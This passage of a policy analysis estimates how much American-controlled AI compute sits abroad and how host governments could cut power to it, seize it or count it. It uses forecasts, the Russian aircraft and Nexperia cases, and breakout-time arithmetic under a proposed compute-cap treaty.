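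Knuhtsen and colleagues count a project as real if it has a site, equipment on order, a grid agreement or a building going up. The first phase of Stargate UAE and Google's site in Visakhapatnam meet this standard. The 3-gigawatt South Korean proposal, which has no named owner on Epoch AI's list, probably doesn't. Foreign plans also depend more on a few very large projects than plans in the United States do, so they probably need a larger discount.

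Construction figures avoid much of this problem. The Americas have about 80% of the 31.7 gigawatts under construction worldwide, according to Cushman & Wakefield's *Dallas, Texas Ranked No. 1 Primary Data Market in the World*. West Texas alone has 2.9 gigawatts, more than Europe, the Middle East and Africa together. If all capacity in the Americas is counted as being in the United States and the rest as foreign, the offshore share of this new capacity is 15%, the same as for existing capacity. Some of the foreign capacity may be in China, which would lower the share, and some of the capacity in the Americas is in Canada or Brazil, which would raise it.

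### A slower American grid

Data center projects in the United States face growing opposition. In the first three months of 2026, developers delayed or canceled at least 75 projects worth more than $130 billion, according to a Data Center Watch count reported in Fortune (2026). About a dozen states have considered moratoriums on construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that the moratoriums mostly cover places where developers were building little. In Maine, where the legislature passed a statewide ban that the governor vetoed, developers had planned less than 5 megawatts.

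Waits for power are a more serious constraint. According to Polifke, a large new user waits an average of 5.0 years for a grid connection in the Americas and 5.2 years in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The average is 2.7 years in Asia and the Pacific. A company that gives up on an American site because of the grid therefore has little reason to expect a quicker connection in Europe, but it might get one in Asia.

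Many American developers avoid the wait for grid power by generating their own from gas. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that this can save a year or more. Counting such sites, it puts the typical time from approval to operation at 24 months in the United States, compared with 22 in the Emirates, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. But large turbines now take two to three years or more to arrive. The IEA expects only 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power at data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States.

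If the whole American build-out ran a year late, the United States would have only its 2030 capacity in 2031. With forecast growth of 25% between those years, that would be about 204 gigawatts instead of 255. If the chips for the missing 51 gigawatts sat idle, the offshore share would rise from 14% to 17%, even though American companies had no more capacity abroad than forecast. If the companies installed a quarter of those chips at their own foreign sites, the share would reach 21%.

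They would have trouble moving more than that. A quarter of the missing capacity is about 13 gigawatts, more than all the capacity they are known to have planned abroad. A delay would also affect the share more before 2031, because a year's growth is then a larger part of the total.

### A larger European build-out

In Europe 2031's more ambitious scenario, Europe has 15% of the world's compute by 2031 instead of 5%, which lowers the American share by about 9 points, China's by about 1.5, and other countries' slightly.

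In this scenario, the offshore share rises no matter who controls the new European chips. If American companies controlled none of the extra 10 points, the share of their compute abroad would still rise from 14% to about 16%, because they would have fewer chips at home. It would be about 22% if they controlled half of those points and about 23% if they controlled two thirds.

The scenario requires about 37 more gigawatts in Europe, on top of 21 that developers may not finish. Because large sites take years to build, most of the extra capacity would have to open in 2030 or 2031. The scenario is therefore unlikely for 2030, and Europe would need much shorter waits for power to achieve it.

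### A setback in the Gulf

Europe 2031 counts gigawatt-scale projects totaling 5 gigawatts in the Emirates and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia, which together are 2.3% of its world total for 2031. If all of them failed and the chips went to the United States, the offshore share would fall from 14% to about 12%.

A partial failure is more likely. Knight Frank counts more than 14 gigawatts of capacity announced in the Middle East and North Africa over 18 months but expects about 5 gigawatts of total supply before the end of the decade, because demand won't support more. If developers built the same proportion of the 8.5 gigawatts, about 3 would open and the offshore share would be between 12% and 13%.

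Renewed fighting could reduce this further. Phillips-Robins and colleagues model a short war that delays construction by six months and a long one that delays it by a year. In the short war, returns on an Emirati data center are about 1.7% below those on an American one. In the long war, construction other than computer equipment costs 20% more and insurance costs 1% of the investment each year. Returns are 7.8% below the American level, and the Emirates fall to sixth of the ten countries in the ranking. The study cites an estimate that war insurance costs $5 million for $100 million of coverage, 19 times the earlier price.

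The Gulf affects the offshore share less than the publicity around its projects suggests. Under the ownership test, American companies may control less than two thirds of Gulf compute, in which case losing that compute would affect the share even less.

### The input that matters most

The table compares the scenarios for 2031. If the American build-out is late, a quarter of the missing chips go to American-controlled sites abroad and the rest sit idle.

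| Scenario | In the United States | In Europe and elsewhere | Offshore share at one half | At two thirds | At four fifths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe 2031 forecast | 69% | 16% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Half the foreign capacity never opens, and its chips go to the United States | 77% | 8% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| All the Gulf projects fail | 71% | 14% | 9% | 12% | 14% |
| American build-out runs a year late | 55% | 19% | 18% | 21% | 24% |
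| Europe reaches 15% | 60% | 26% | 19% | 23% | 27% |

The offshore share depends most on the foreign part of world compute, and therefore on the completion of foreign projects relative to American ones. If American companies control two thirds of foreign compute, raising the foreign part from 8% to 26% raises the offshore share from 7% to 23%. The second most important factor is the fraction of foreign compute that American companies control. Raising that fraction from one half to four fifths adds only about 5 points to the offshore share in the main forecast.

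The offshore share seems most likely to be between 10% and 20% in 2030, about the same range as today. If Americans control two thirds of foreign compute, the share would reach 20% in 2031 only if foreign compute made up about 22% of the world total instead of 16%. That would take another 23 gigawatts abroad, about as much as all the gigawatt-scale projects that Europe 2031 lists outside the United States, China and Europe.

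## What a host government can do with American chips on its soil

A host government could probably stop an American company from using a data center within hours or days, because it controls the police, the power lines and the cables. Using the chips itself would be much harder, because the company can remotely lock the machines or erase what is on them. In a crisis over a compute cap, the government would usually only need to stop the work, not run anything on the chips.

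Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host governments may gain leverage over American decisions, which they could use in a diplomatic dispute. The United States would find this leverage hard to escape because moving the sites would be so expensive.

### Six measures

The times in the table are rough judgments. They assume that the government already has the legal powers it needs.

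| Measure | Time to take effect | Who has to cooperate | Can the host undo it? | What the company can still do remotely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut grid power | About an hour, or days if the site has generators | Grid operator | Yes, within days | Run on generators and copy its work out |
| Withdraw permits | Days to months | Regulators, local authorities, perhaps courts | Yes, but the company may have left | Keep running until someone enforces the decision |
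| Order the operator to stop | Hours to days | The operator's local staff | Yes, quickly | Refuse, and run the site from the United States |
| Send inspectors | Hours to days | Site staff, or else the police | Yes | Erase or encrypt files before they arrive |
| Block removal of equipment | Almost at once | Customs and police | Yes | Use the chips where they are, or disable them |
| Seize the site | Hours for the building, weeks or months to use the chips | Police or army, then skilled engineers | Only partly, because data and trust may be gone | Lock the chips, erase models, withhold software and parts |

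### Cutting the power

Several governments already limit power to data centers when electricity is short. During a cold snap in January 2026, the US energy secretary let PJM, the grid operator for 67 million people from Chicago to Virginia, tell data centers and factories to switch to backup generators (Bloomberg, *Top US Grid Gets OK to Divert Data Center Power to Households*, 2026). A similar order in May lasted three days (Gibson Dunn, *DOE's Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers' Backup Power*). By July, PJM had received six such authorizations since May (Spotlight PA, 2026), and the government had issued one for a grid that runs from Montana to Louisiana. Another order followed in October (Combs, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, 2026).

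Irish authorities have drafted a stricter procedure that would give data centers an hour's notice to cut their demand by up to half, and those that didn't comply could lose power altogether (Business Post, *Data centres to get one hour's notice to halve power usage*). Australia is considering rules that could force data centers to power down to keep the grid stable (Hannam 2026, *Data centres without sufficient firm power could be switched off*).

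These cases show that a grid operator can act fast and that ordinary democracies have the technical means. But in each case the goal was to prevent blackouts. A government that wanted to stop a training run might need a different law, although a company would have little time to challenge the order in court. The American orders also moved data centers onto their own generators, so the computers could keep running.

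Generators can run a large site only as long as the fuel lasts. The hypothetical 100-megawatt site in Lisbon would draw about 120 megawatts with cooling, or 2,880 megawatt-hours a day. At roughly 250 liters of diesel per megawatt-hour, it would burn 720,000 liters a day, or about 24 tanker trucks' worth. Police could easily stop the trucks, but a single day's fuel in the tanks would be enough for about ten runs at the draft treaty's limit. To stop the work sooner, police would have to enter the site and turn off the generators. A site that generates its own power from gas is similarly vulnerable, because someone can close the pipeline valve.

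A power cut does little lasting damage. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they would lose at most hours of work if they could still access the latest copy. The cost to the owner is also fairly small. If the Lisbon site had 50,000 chips at $30,000 each and the owner wrote them off over six years, a week without power would waste about $5 million of their value. Lost rent and penalties owed to customers could be several times that.

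### Permits, orders and inspectors

A data center depends on many official decisions, including zoning, environmental permits, water rights and grid connections. The law firm Quinn Emanuel points out in *AI Data Center Buildout* that the host gains bargaining power once the investor has spent the money, because the investor can't move the building. National, regional and city authorities may each control some of the permits, so a national government can't always act alone.

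Thailand shows how unclear these powers can be. In September 2026, The Nation Thailand's *Thailand pauses 166 data centre projects to rewrite rules* (2026) reported that four panels had a month to draft new standards for water, power, sites and the environment. Stan (2026), in *Thailand halts 49 data centres, more than it has running*, described a suspension of 49 builds after a complaint in Bangkok revealed that developers could get permits for data centers as warehouses. But in November, EconoTimes' *AFP Reports Thailand Asked Developers to Pause 49 Data Center Projects* (2026) reported that officials said they had only asked the developers of the 49 projects to consider a voluntary pause. Because the case mostly involves unfinished sites, it offers little evidence of whether Thailand could use permits to close a running one, which would be a slow process anyway.

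A direct order to stop is faster. Many governments can lawfully compel companies to hand over data or change how they operate, according to Brookings. Engineers in California could ignore the order and keep the machines running, even without instructions from Washington. Technicians in Lisbon would have more to fear from disobeying. Three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Russian prosecutors warned, according to news reports, that helping a foreign state or organization against Russia's security could be treason, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. A democratic host would threaten much lighter penalties, but local staff would probably still obey local law. The company could run the site without them until too many parts had failed.

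Inspectors can count the chips and read the power meters, but they can't easily tell what the chips are computing without the operator's help. If they also have the authority to disconnect equipment, they can unplug the fiber cables to stop the site from receiving further instructions. A training run already under way might continue, but the United States couldn't use the finished model until someone got it out of the building. That might not be hard, because a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte and fits on a thumb-sized drive.

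### Keeping or seizing the equipment

A host government would lose almost nothing by banning export of the chips. Even without a ban, the company would struggle to empty a large site in time, because a hundred megawatts of GB300 servers would fill about 700 racks, each weighing more than a tonne.

Brookings notes that Nvidia's H100 and H200 are portable enough to smuggle, while the WSE-3, made by the American company Cerebras, is much harder to steal. A government that seized H100s could spread them across several buildings, where American intelligence agencies would have more trouble finding them.

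An American company could respond to a seizure with a claim under an investment treaty, if one applied. Quinn Emanuel counts at least 2,608 such treaties and similar agreements in force, and most let an investor take a host state to arbitration. But tribunals usually award money and seldom order a government to restore a permit or reverse a law. Some treaties also make exceptions for national security. The threat of a claim could discourage a host from keeping the chips permanently, but it wouldn't restore power to them during a crisis.

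### What the company can do from a distance

The operator of a data center manages its servers over a network, so its engineers can stop jobs, delete files and switch machines off from another continent. A careful company would also encrypt its models and keep the keys in the United States. Chips that lose power also lose the contents of their working memory, including any copies of the keys, so police who seized the data center after a shutdown would find encrypted files they couldn't read.

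The weak point of remote erasure is the site's network connection. If the host cuts the network cables before the power, the models and keys may still be in memory, and the company can't send the command to erase them. The company could set the machines to shut down whenever they lose contact with headquarters. That would protect the models, but it would also let anyone who damaged a cable stop the whole site.

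Erasing a model leaves the chips intact. A government with good engineers could install new software on them and run a model whose weights are public. To prevent this, the company or the chipmaker would need a lock in the chip or in its firmware, the basic software that starts it. It isn't clear that anyone could lock the AI chips now in use this way. Google's TPUs would probably be harder to reuse than Nvidia's chips, because far fewer engineers outside Google know how to run them.

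Withholding software updates and spare parts works even more slowly. Parts fail all the time in a large cluster, but the host government could take working parts from some servers to repair others. It might lose a tenth of the machines that way and still have most of the site's computing capacity.

These measures all make the chips less useful to the host, but none lets the United States use them again. If Portugal were trying to enforce the cap, an American company that shut down its own chips in Lisbon would be doing what Portugal wanted. The threat of a remote shutdown can therefore discourage a host that wants to seize the chips for its own use, but not one that only wants them to stop running.

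### Local landlords and American owners

A host government has more options if local companies own parts of the site. At Stargate UAE, G42 owns the buildings and probably the chips, and Abu Dhabi's utility supplies the power. The Emirati government could act through G42 without a public order. A landlord that runs the cooling can also stop a site faster than the grid operator, because liquid-cooled servers have to shut down within minutes if the pumps stop. OpenAI and Oracle would still have the passwords, but if G42 owns the chips, it could legally keep the hardware and look for another operator.

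Google's planned site in Visakhapatnam would give the Indian government fewer options. Google will presumably own the chips and run the buildings, so officials would have to give orders to Google or to the grid operator. If Google added its own generators, officials might have to send the police. Sending the police could take a few days longer and would be a more open confrontation, but Google could not keep them out.

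Local ownership also doesn't guarantee that a host can use the chips. Canada has committed $2 billion to its own AI infrastructure, but American cloud companies still run key facilities, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. If those companies withdrew, Canada would have the machines but need people who could run them.

### Russia's leased aircraft

Russia's treatment of foreign planes in 2022 is the best-documented recent case of a state keeping expensive foreign-owned equipment. Russian airlines flew hundreds of planes leased from companies in Ireland, Dubai and elsewhere. *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Butcher 2025), a judgment of the High Court in London, recounts the events almost day by day.

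Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022. Two days later AerCap, one of the largest aircraft leasing companies, asked 16 airlines to move its planes to France, Spain or Ireland. Within a week the owners were ending leases and ordering the airlines to ground the planes. The Russian aviation authority told airlines to report these demands and not to suspend flights without its confirmation. From March 6 it advised them to stop flying foreign-registered leased planes abroad, where the owners could have them detained. Russia's ban on exporting aircraft took effect on March 10.

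The owners also tried to stop the planes through paperwork. On March 12 Bermuda, where many of the planes were registered, suspended their certificates of airworthiness. Two days later President Putin signed a law that let Russia issue its own certificates. New rules that month allowed Russia to register a plane without its owner's consent.

By March 22, Russia's transport minister said that almost 800 planes were on the Russian register and that the country had lost 78 that were abroad at the time. AerCap recovered some planes that were already outside Russia and a few that airlines flew out before the ban. It failed to recover others, including planes that left the Dominican Republic despite its attempt to hold them there.

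Western governments banned the sale of aircraft parts to Russia, but this did not ground the fleet quickly. In a June 2022 plan, the Russian government expected at least 70% of the foreign planes to still be in service at the end of 2025. Putin was less sure, and that September he wondered aloud whether Russia could fly them for one, two or three more years.

The owners eventually got money from their insurers. In June 2025 Butcher ruled that they had lost the planes because of the export ban and could claim on their war-risk insurance. The ruling covered claims of $4.5 billion for 147 planes and 16 engines, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurers Must Pay Up for Jets Seized by Russia, UK Judge Rules* (2025). That September, more than three years after the owners lost the planes, the court refused the insurers permission to appeal. The airline news service ch-aviation put the amount the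 insurers owed at more than $1 billion.

Russia's seizure of foreign-owned planes shows how quickly a government can keep equipment on its soil and how little the owner's legal title helps, but it is a poor guide to how easily a host could use American chips. Russian airlines already had the planes, and their pilots and mechanics knew how to operate them. The planes could still fly after their certificates were suspended, so Russia only had to issue new documents, whereas a host government can't replace a missing encryption key by decree. Chips also lose value faster than planes do. If the world's compute keeps doubling every nine months, a cluster that a host keeps for three years will fall to a sixteenth of its original share of the total.

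In one way, though, a host government enforcing a compute cap would have an easier task than Russia did. It would only need to keep the chips idle, while Russia needed to keep the planes flying because foreign models carried about 95% of its air passengers.

### The Dutch order at Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. It is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen but owned by a Chinese company, Wingtech. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister used the Goods Availability Act against Nexperia, the first use of that law since 1952. The government believed that Nexperia's chief executive was improperly moving technology, money and other assets to a foreign entity, according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025).

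The order barred any change to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff for a year, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains. The minister could block or reverse company decisions, but normal production could continue, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Separately, some of Nexperia's board members went to court in Amsterdam. The court suspended the chief executive and gave a trustee control of all but one of the company's shares, so Wingtech still owned Nexperia but could no longer run it.

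China then restricted exports from Nexperia's sites in China, where the company packages many of its chips, and European carmakers ran short of them. The minister suspended the order on November 19, after seven weeks. The government called the suspension a response to Chinese goodwill over supplies. It also looks like a retreat under pressure, although the court's measures stayed in place.

Nexperia's headquarters has not regained control of its Chinese sites, which the company says it lost in October 2025. It is now seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants, alleging that they built a competing supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). In November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to drop some of its claims in Chinese courts or pay up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling had no legal effect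 in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026). The court-appointed officials are now looking for investors to take a majority or minority stake (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026).

The Dutch order is only a loose parallel for a data center. The Netherlands had authority over the company's headquarters as well as its land, and most of the managers it needed were in Nijmegen. Portugal would have authority over an American cloud company's local branch, but the engineers and passwords would be in the United States. The Chinese factories are a closer match, because a foreign headquarters lost control of sites it still owned. But an American data center, unlike a factory that packages simple chips, may not be able to run without a connection to its headquarters.

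### Whether hosts would dare

Most host governments depend on American companies for much more than one data center. These governments provide land and electricity, while foreign firms keep the chips and the models. In a dispute, the United States could withhold new chips, cut off cloud services that a host's banks and ministries use every day, or threaten to withdraw military protection. Losing cloud services would hurt within hours, much sooner than a stop to chip deliveries.

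The Nexperia case suggests that such pressure can work. The Dutch government gave up its order in less than two months, when the damage was mainly a shortage of simple chips. The prospect of a similar or worse shortage of cloud computing could deter a government from acting at all.

The United States could lose this leverage. The Georgetown research center CSET argues in *U.S. AI Statecraft* that partnerships with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia could harm American interests if that happens. Hosts also have some alternatives. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh, and some Gulf customers chose Chinese platforms when American ones involved extra reviews, according to War on the Rocks, a defense policy journal. Huawei couldn't replace a gigawatt of Nvidia chips, but it might be able to run routine government software such as payroll.

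A treaty crisis could also make hosts more willing to risk losing access to new chips. Governments that signed a compute cap because they feared superintelligence might see an American breakout from the cap as a much greater danger to their people than a year without new chips. The threat to withhold chips would be weaker still if the treaty already restricted new ones. Hosts could also act together, and Washington would find it hard to punish all of Europe without badly damaging the business of its own cloud companies.

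Russia kept the planes even though it depended on Western parts, but it was already under heavy sanctions and had less to lose. The Netherlands had a lot to lose and soon backed down. Most hosts of American chips are more like the Netherlands in normal times. We can only guess how much a treaty crisis would change that, and the effect would vary by country. The Emirates, which host American troops and came under Iranian attack in 2026, would probably be among the last to cut the power. A European government with a treaty obligation and strong public support seems more likely to.

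A host could also announce that it would cut the power to the chips if the United States left the treaty. The threat would be fairly believable because the host could carry it out in a day and reverse it a week later. But it would be a weak deterrent because about 85% of American-controlled compute is probably in the United States, where no foreign government can switch it off.

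## How capacity abroad changes American breakout time

If every host government cut off the American chips on its soil, a very large American training run would take a few days longer, or possibly no longer at all. Developers would probably run it at a handful of very large sites, and the largest are all in the United States. Foreign capacity matters more if breaking out takes months of experiments, or if a treaty sets a low limit and leaves some chips abroad uncounted.

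### The formula

breakout time = operations needed ÷ (usable chips × speed of each chip × fraction of that speed achieved)

usable chips = chips at home + (chips abroad × chance of keeping access)

Suppose the United States wants to complete a run of 10^28 operations, 10,000 times the draft treaty's limit, on 10 million H100-equivalents. That is probably a little under a third of what American companies own today. Each H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the chips achieve 40% of that speed, the run takes about 29 days. If 12% of the chips are abroad and host countries cut off all of them, 8.8 million remain and the run takes 33 days.

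If there is an even chance of keeping the foreign chips, the formula counts half of them and gives 31 days, which is an average of two outcomes. If the hosts act together, the run will take 29 days with the foreign chips or 33 days without them.

The table shows how long the same run takes at other offshore shares.

| Offshore share | Hosts cut off half of the chips abroad | Hosts cut off all of them |
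|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31 days | 33 days |
| 15% | 32 days | 34 days |
| 20% | 33 days | 37 days |
| 33% | 35 days | 44 days |
| 50% | 39 days | 59 days |

Other inputs, such as training efficiency, can change breakout time more than foreign capacity does. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that developers achieve 15 to 35% of peak speed in the main stage of training, and less in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. With all 10 million chips, the run takes 33 days at 35% and 78 days at 15%. The small drop to 35% therefore adds as much time as losing every foreign site in the example.

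The length of the run also depends on the number format. An H100 can do 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). That is twice the 16-bit speed in the example. A developer who could do the whole run in 8-bit arithmetic at the same efficiency would finish in about 15 days.

Reaching a given level of ability also takes fewer operations over time. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that AI would keep improving under a compute cap because researchers would find better algorithms and training data. Halving the operations needed for a dangerous model would halve the breakout time, which would outweigh the loss of any plausible offshore share of compute.

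The offshore share makes no practical difference to a run near the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations. The 10 million chips would finish it in just over four minutes, or just under five without the 12% that are abroad.

### Where the largest sites are

The formula treats all chips as one pool, but developers prefer to train on a few large sites. Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centers, and the five with the most compute are all in the United States. SpaceXAI's site in Memphis has grown from 1.11 million H100-equivalents in an earlier estimate to 1.475 million. The figures for sites abroad come from Epoch AI's list of individual data centers.

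| Site | Country | Owner of the chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | United States | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | United States | Oracle | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle | United States | Amazon | 818,000 |
| Prometheus | United States | Meta | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | United States | Microsoft | 769,000 |
| Stargate UAE, first phase | United Arab Emirates | Probably G42 | About 250,000, none confirmed running |
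| Batam | Indonesia | Oracle | 84,000 |
| Sines | Portugal | Nscale | 32,000 |

A larger foreign site in Johor, Malaysia, was due to reach 490,000 H100-equivalents in October 2026. It belongs to DayOne, whose customers are largely Chinese, so it probably adds little to American-controlled compute.

The five American sites have a combined 4.85 million H100-equivalents, probably about as many as American companies own abroad. Even if every foreign host cut the power to its American-owned chips, the five sites could finish the 10^28 run in about 60 days at 40% of peak speed. New Carlisle uses Amazon's own chips, which may be hard to combine with Nvidia's in one run. Without it, the other four would need about 73 days.

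Both figures assume that the companies stop all other work at these sites. Epoch AI cautions that a data center can run many jobs at once and that several customers may share it. At four of the five sites, the owner is a different company from the AI developer that mainly uses the site or has to share it, so the US government might need to settle who gets priority before a joint run could start.

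By early 2028, Stargate UAE could be among the largest American-controlled AI computing sites. Epoch AI projects 2 million H100-equivalents for the full cluster, compared with 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, 3.5 million at a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and 2 million at Google's Goodnight site in Texas. A run on these four would take about 26 days. If the Emirates cut off Stargate UAE, SpaceXAI's Memphis site could replace it. At its present density and planned size, Memphis would have about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, and the run would take 27 days.

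Losing a foreign site therefore reduces a run's compute only by the difference between that site and the best unused American one. The loss would be serious only if no American site came close in size. The completed Abu Dhabi campus, at 10 million H100-equivalents, would be nearly three times as large as Hyperion, but it is unlikely to reach that size by 2030.

American sites should also keep growing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that the leading site in 2030 would have 2 million chips, each several times as fast as today's, and need 9 gigawatts. Such a site could finish the 10^28 run in about two weeks by itself. But few places can supply 9 gigawatts, so companies may have to split their largest runs among several sites. That would make foreign sites more useful, although a developer would probably link nearby American sites first.

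### Customers, experiments and training

Foreign sites can affect training even if they only serve users. A company that lost them would have to drop those users or serve them from the United States, with chips it could otherwise use for research and training.

OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between serving users and research and development (R&D), which includes training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent most of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 on R&D and less than a third on serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

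Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes how much of its compute is abroad. Suppose each has 15% there and uses all of it to serve users. If OpenAI lost those chips and moved their users to American sites, the compute available for R&D would fall from 50% of the original total to 35%. A training run that used all of its R&D compute would take 43% longer. If Anthropic did the same, and its split is 70% for R&D and 30% for users, its run would take 27% longer. If the companies stopped serving those users instead, their runs would take no longer.

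American companies would probably drop at least some of the customers who lose service when a host country cuts off a data center. If Portugal cut off one in Lisbon, many of those customers would be in Portugal, and the American company would have little reason to slow a national emergency project to keep serving them. Nor would it need to keep serving them to hide the breakout, because host countries would act only after learning of it. The harder cases are data centers that serve several countries, as Google's in Visakhapatnam is supposed to do.

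The United States as a whole also has more compute it could redirect than any one lab does. The five American labs that Epoch AI covers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running worldwide then, assuming chips take three months to install. If 70% of those were American-owned and in the United States, at least 5 million there were doing something other than the labs' work, about twice as many as American companies owned abroad.

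Many of these chips run the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media, or serve cloud customers. About half of Meta's chips ran such recommendation systems in mid-2025. The government could take these chips before any that the labs use for research or to serve paying users, though it would need legal authority and have to compensate the owners. This reserve may shrink, because Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, while new computing capacity worldwide is growing about 2.5-fold.

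A lab can also free up compute by stopping experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs, which produce the released models, took only 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The shares at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to work such as trial runs, synthetic data and unreleased models. If OpenAI still spends about a tenth of its R&D compute on final runs, they use only 5% of all its compute. Even if it took 15% of its total compute from R&D to replace foreign sites, the R&D compute left would be seven times what final runs use.

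However, a country that has obeyed a cap for years may need new experiments before it can train a much stronger model. If the final run is 10 to 23% of the total effort, as at these three companies, a 29-day run implies about 130 to 300 days of work on the same chips. Losing 15% of the chips would add 23 to 54 days. Foreign sites are also more useful for experiments than for the final run, because many experiments fit on a small cluster. The longer timeline would give hosts months to notice and respond.

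Losing compute may slow research less than proportionally, because researchers would drop the least promising experiments first. Gan assumes that the pace of research grows with the square root of compute, so quadrupling compute only doubles the pace. On that assumption, losing 15% of the chips slows research by 8%. The square root hasn't been measured, but the slowdown is likely to be smaller than the share of chips lost.

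### The lead over China

Losing all foreign capacity would reduce the American lead over China in compute, but not by much. American companies own about 82% of the world's AI compute, and Chinese companies own about 8%, counting smuggled chips. Chinese companies also rent an estimated 23% of the compute they use from data centers abroad, which brings the share they use to about 10.4% of the world's total.

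The table assumes that the world has 40 million H100-equivalents and that each country puts all of its chips on one 10^28 run. No country could do that in practice, so the times are useful only for comparison.

| | American compute | Chinese compute | Ratio | American run | Chinese run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No host acts | 82% | 10.4% | 7.9 | 9 days | 70 days |
| Hosts cut off American companies only | 70% | 10.4% | 6.7 | 10 days | 70 days |
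| Hosts cut off both | 70% | 8% | 8.8 | 10 days | 91 days |

If host countries cut off both the United States and China, the American lead grows, because Chinese companies depend more on foreign sites. The November 2026 export rule could also widen the lead, even without a crisis, because it restricts Chinese customers and mostly doesn't affect American companies.

In the second row, where only American companies lose access, the lead shrinks by about two months. If the American stock stopped growing and China's doubled every nine months, China would need about 27 months to close a gap of 7.9 to 1 and 25 months to close one of 6.7 to 1. China probably couldn't expand its stock that fast by itself. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

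The difference between the largest sites is even greater. Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026. The 10^28 run would take more than six years there, compared with about six and a half months at the Memphis site. China may have larger sites that outsiders haven't found.

Finke puts the American lead in model capability, as distinct from the lead in chips, at only about seven months. Chinese developers learn from published American research and from American models, and they would still do so if a foreign government cut the power to an American data center.

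### Whether hosts could stop a breakout

The growth of American capacity abroad has three opposing interpretations. One is that it weakens an American breakout, because host governments can switch the chips off. This is true only if the United States needs those chips for the run, for the experiments before it, or for users it is unwilling to drop. Enough hosts would also have to act together before the work was finished.

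Hosts could probably act in time against a month-long run, because they can stop a site within hours or days. But the United States may not depend on those sites enough for a shutdown to matter much. About 15% of American-controlled compute is abroad today, and the share seems likely to be 10 to 20% in 2030. Losing that share would delay a 29-day run by three to eight days, and American engineers could make up much of the delay by using the remaining chips more efficiently.

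The offshore share would begin to matter at around a third, where a complete cutoff would add about two weeks to the same run. At half, a complete cutoff would double the breakout time. A much lower share would matter if the capacity were all in one place. Even with only 15% of capacity offshore, if a single foreign campus had the newest chips and were twice as large as any American site, its host could cut off access and force the United States to spread its largest run over several smaller sites.

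### Whether chips abroad would escape the count

The second reading is that foreign capacity helps the United States break out because other countries might fail to count it. Gan describes Plan A, an agreement proposed by the AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China declare their compute, inspectors count chips, and training takes place only in data centers the inspectors have audited. If each side declared only the chips on its own soil, the rules would not cover about 15% of American-controlled compute.

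That is a small error in the total. If American companies controlled 10 million H100-equivalents but declared 8.5 million, China would expect the 10^28 run to take 34 days when it could take 29. Counting chips by owner would include most of the missing ones. Counting by user would also include those at Stargate UAE, but inspectors would need to see the leases.

The greater danger is an uncounted site that can exceed a low limit by itself. About 98,000 H100-equivalents could reach a cap of 10^26 operations in 30 days. That is 2% of what American companies probably own abroad and 0.3% of what they own altogether. Oracle's site in Batam would take 35 days, and the first phase of Stargate UAE would take 12 days once its chips were running.

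This risk therefore depends on the size of the largest group of chips that no inspector visits, so negotiators can learn very little about it from the offshore share. A company would need about 800,000 H100-equivalents, or 16% of American-controlled chips abroad, to complete a secret run of 10^28 operations in a year. Epoch AI finds sites that large from satellite images and building permits, so the company would have trouble hiding one. It could more easily hide a smaller run among ordinary customers' workloads in a known cloud data center.

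This reading also requires a host country that is outside the treaty, doesn't check for violations, or quietly helps. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would make this difficult in member countries, because it would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. At full speed, that many chips would take about a week to perform even 10^22 operations. A country outside the treaty could still host much larger clusters, so negotiators would need to either bring in every country with American data centers or ban member countries' companies from using chips in nonmember countries.

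### Whether hosts could make a treaty more credible

The third reading is that American capacity abroad reassures other countries. Hosts could inspect it without asking for access to sites in the United States, and they could treat the chips as collateral that the United States would lose by breaking out. This reassurance would work only if the other parties trusted the hosts. China might accept a count by French inspectors but doubt that the Emirates or Britain would switch off American chips.

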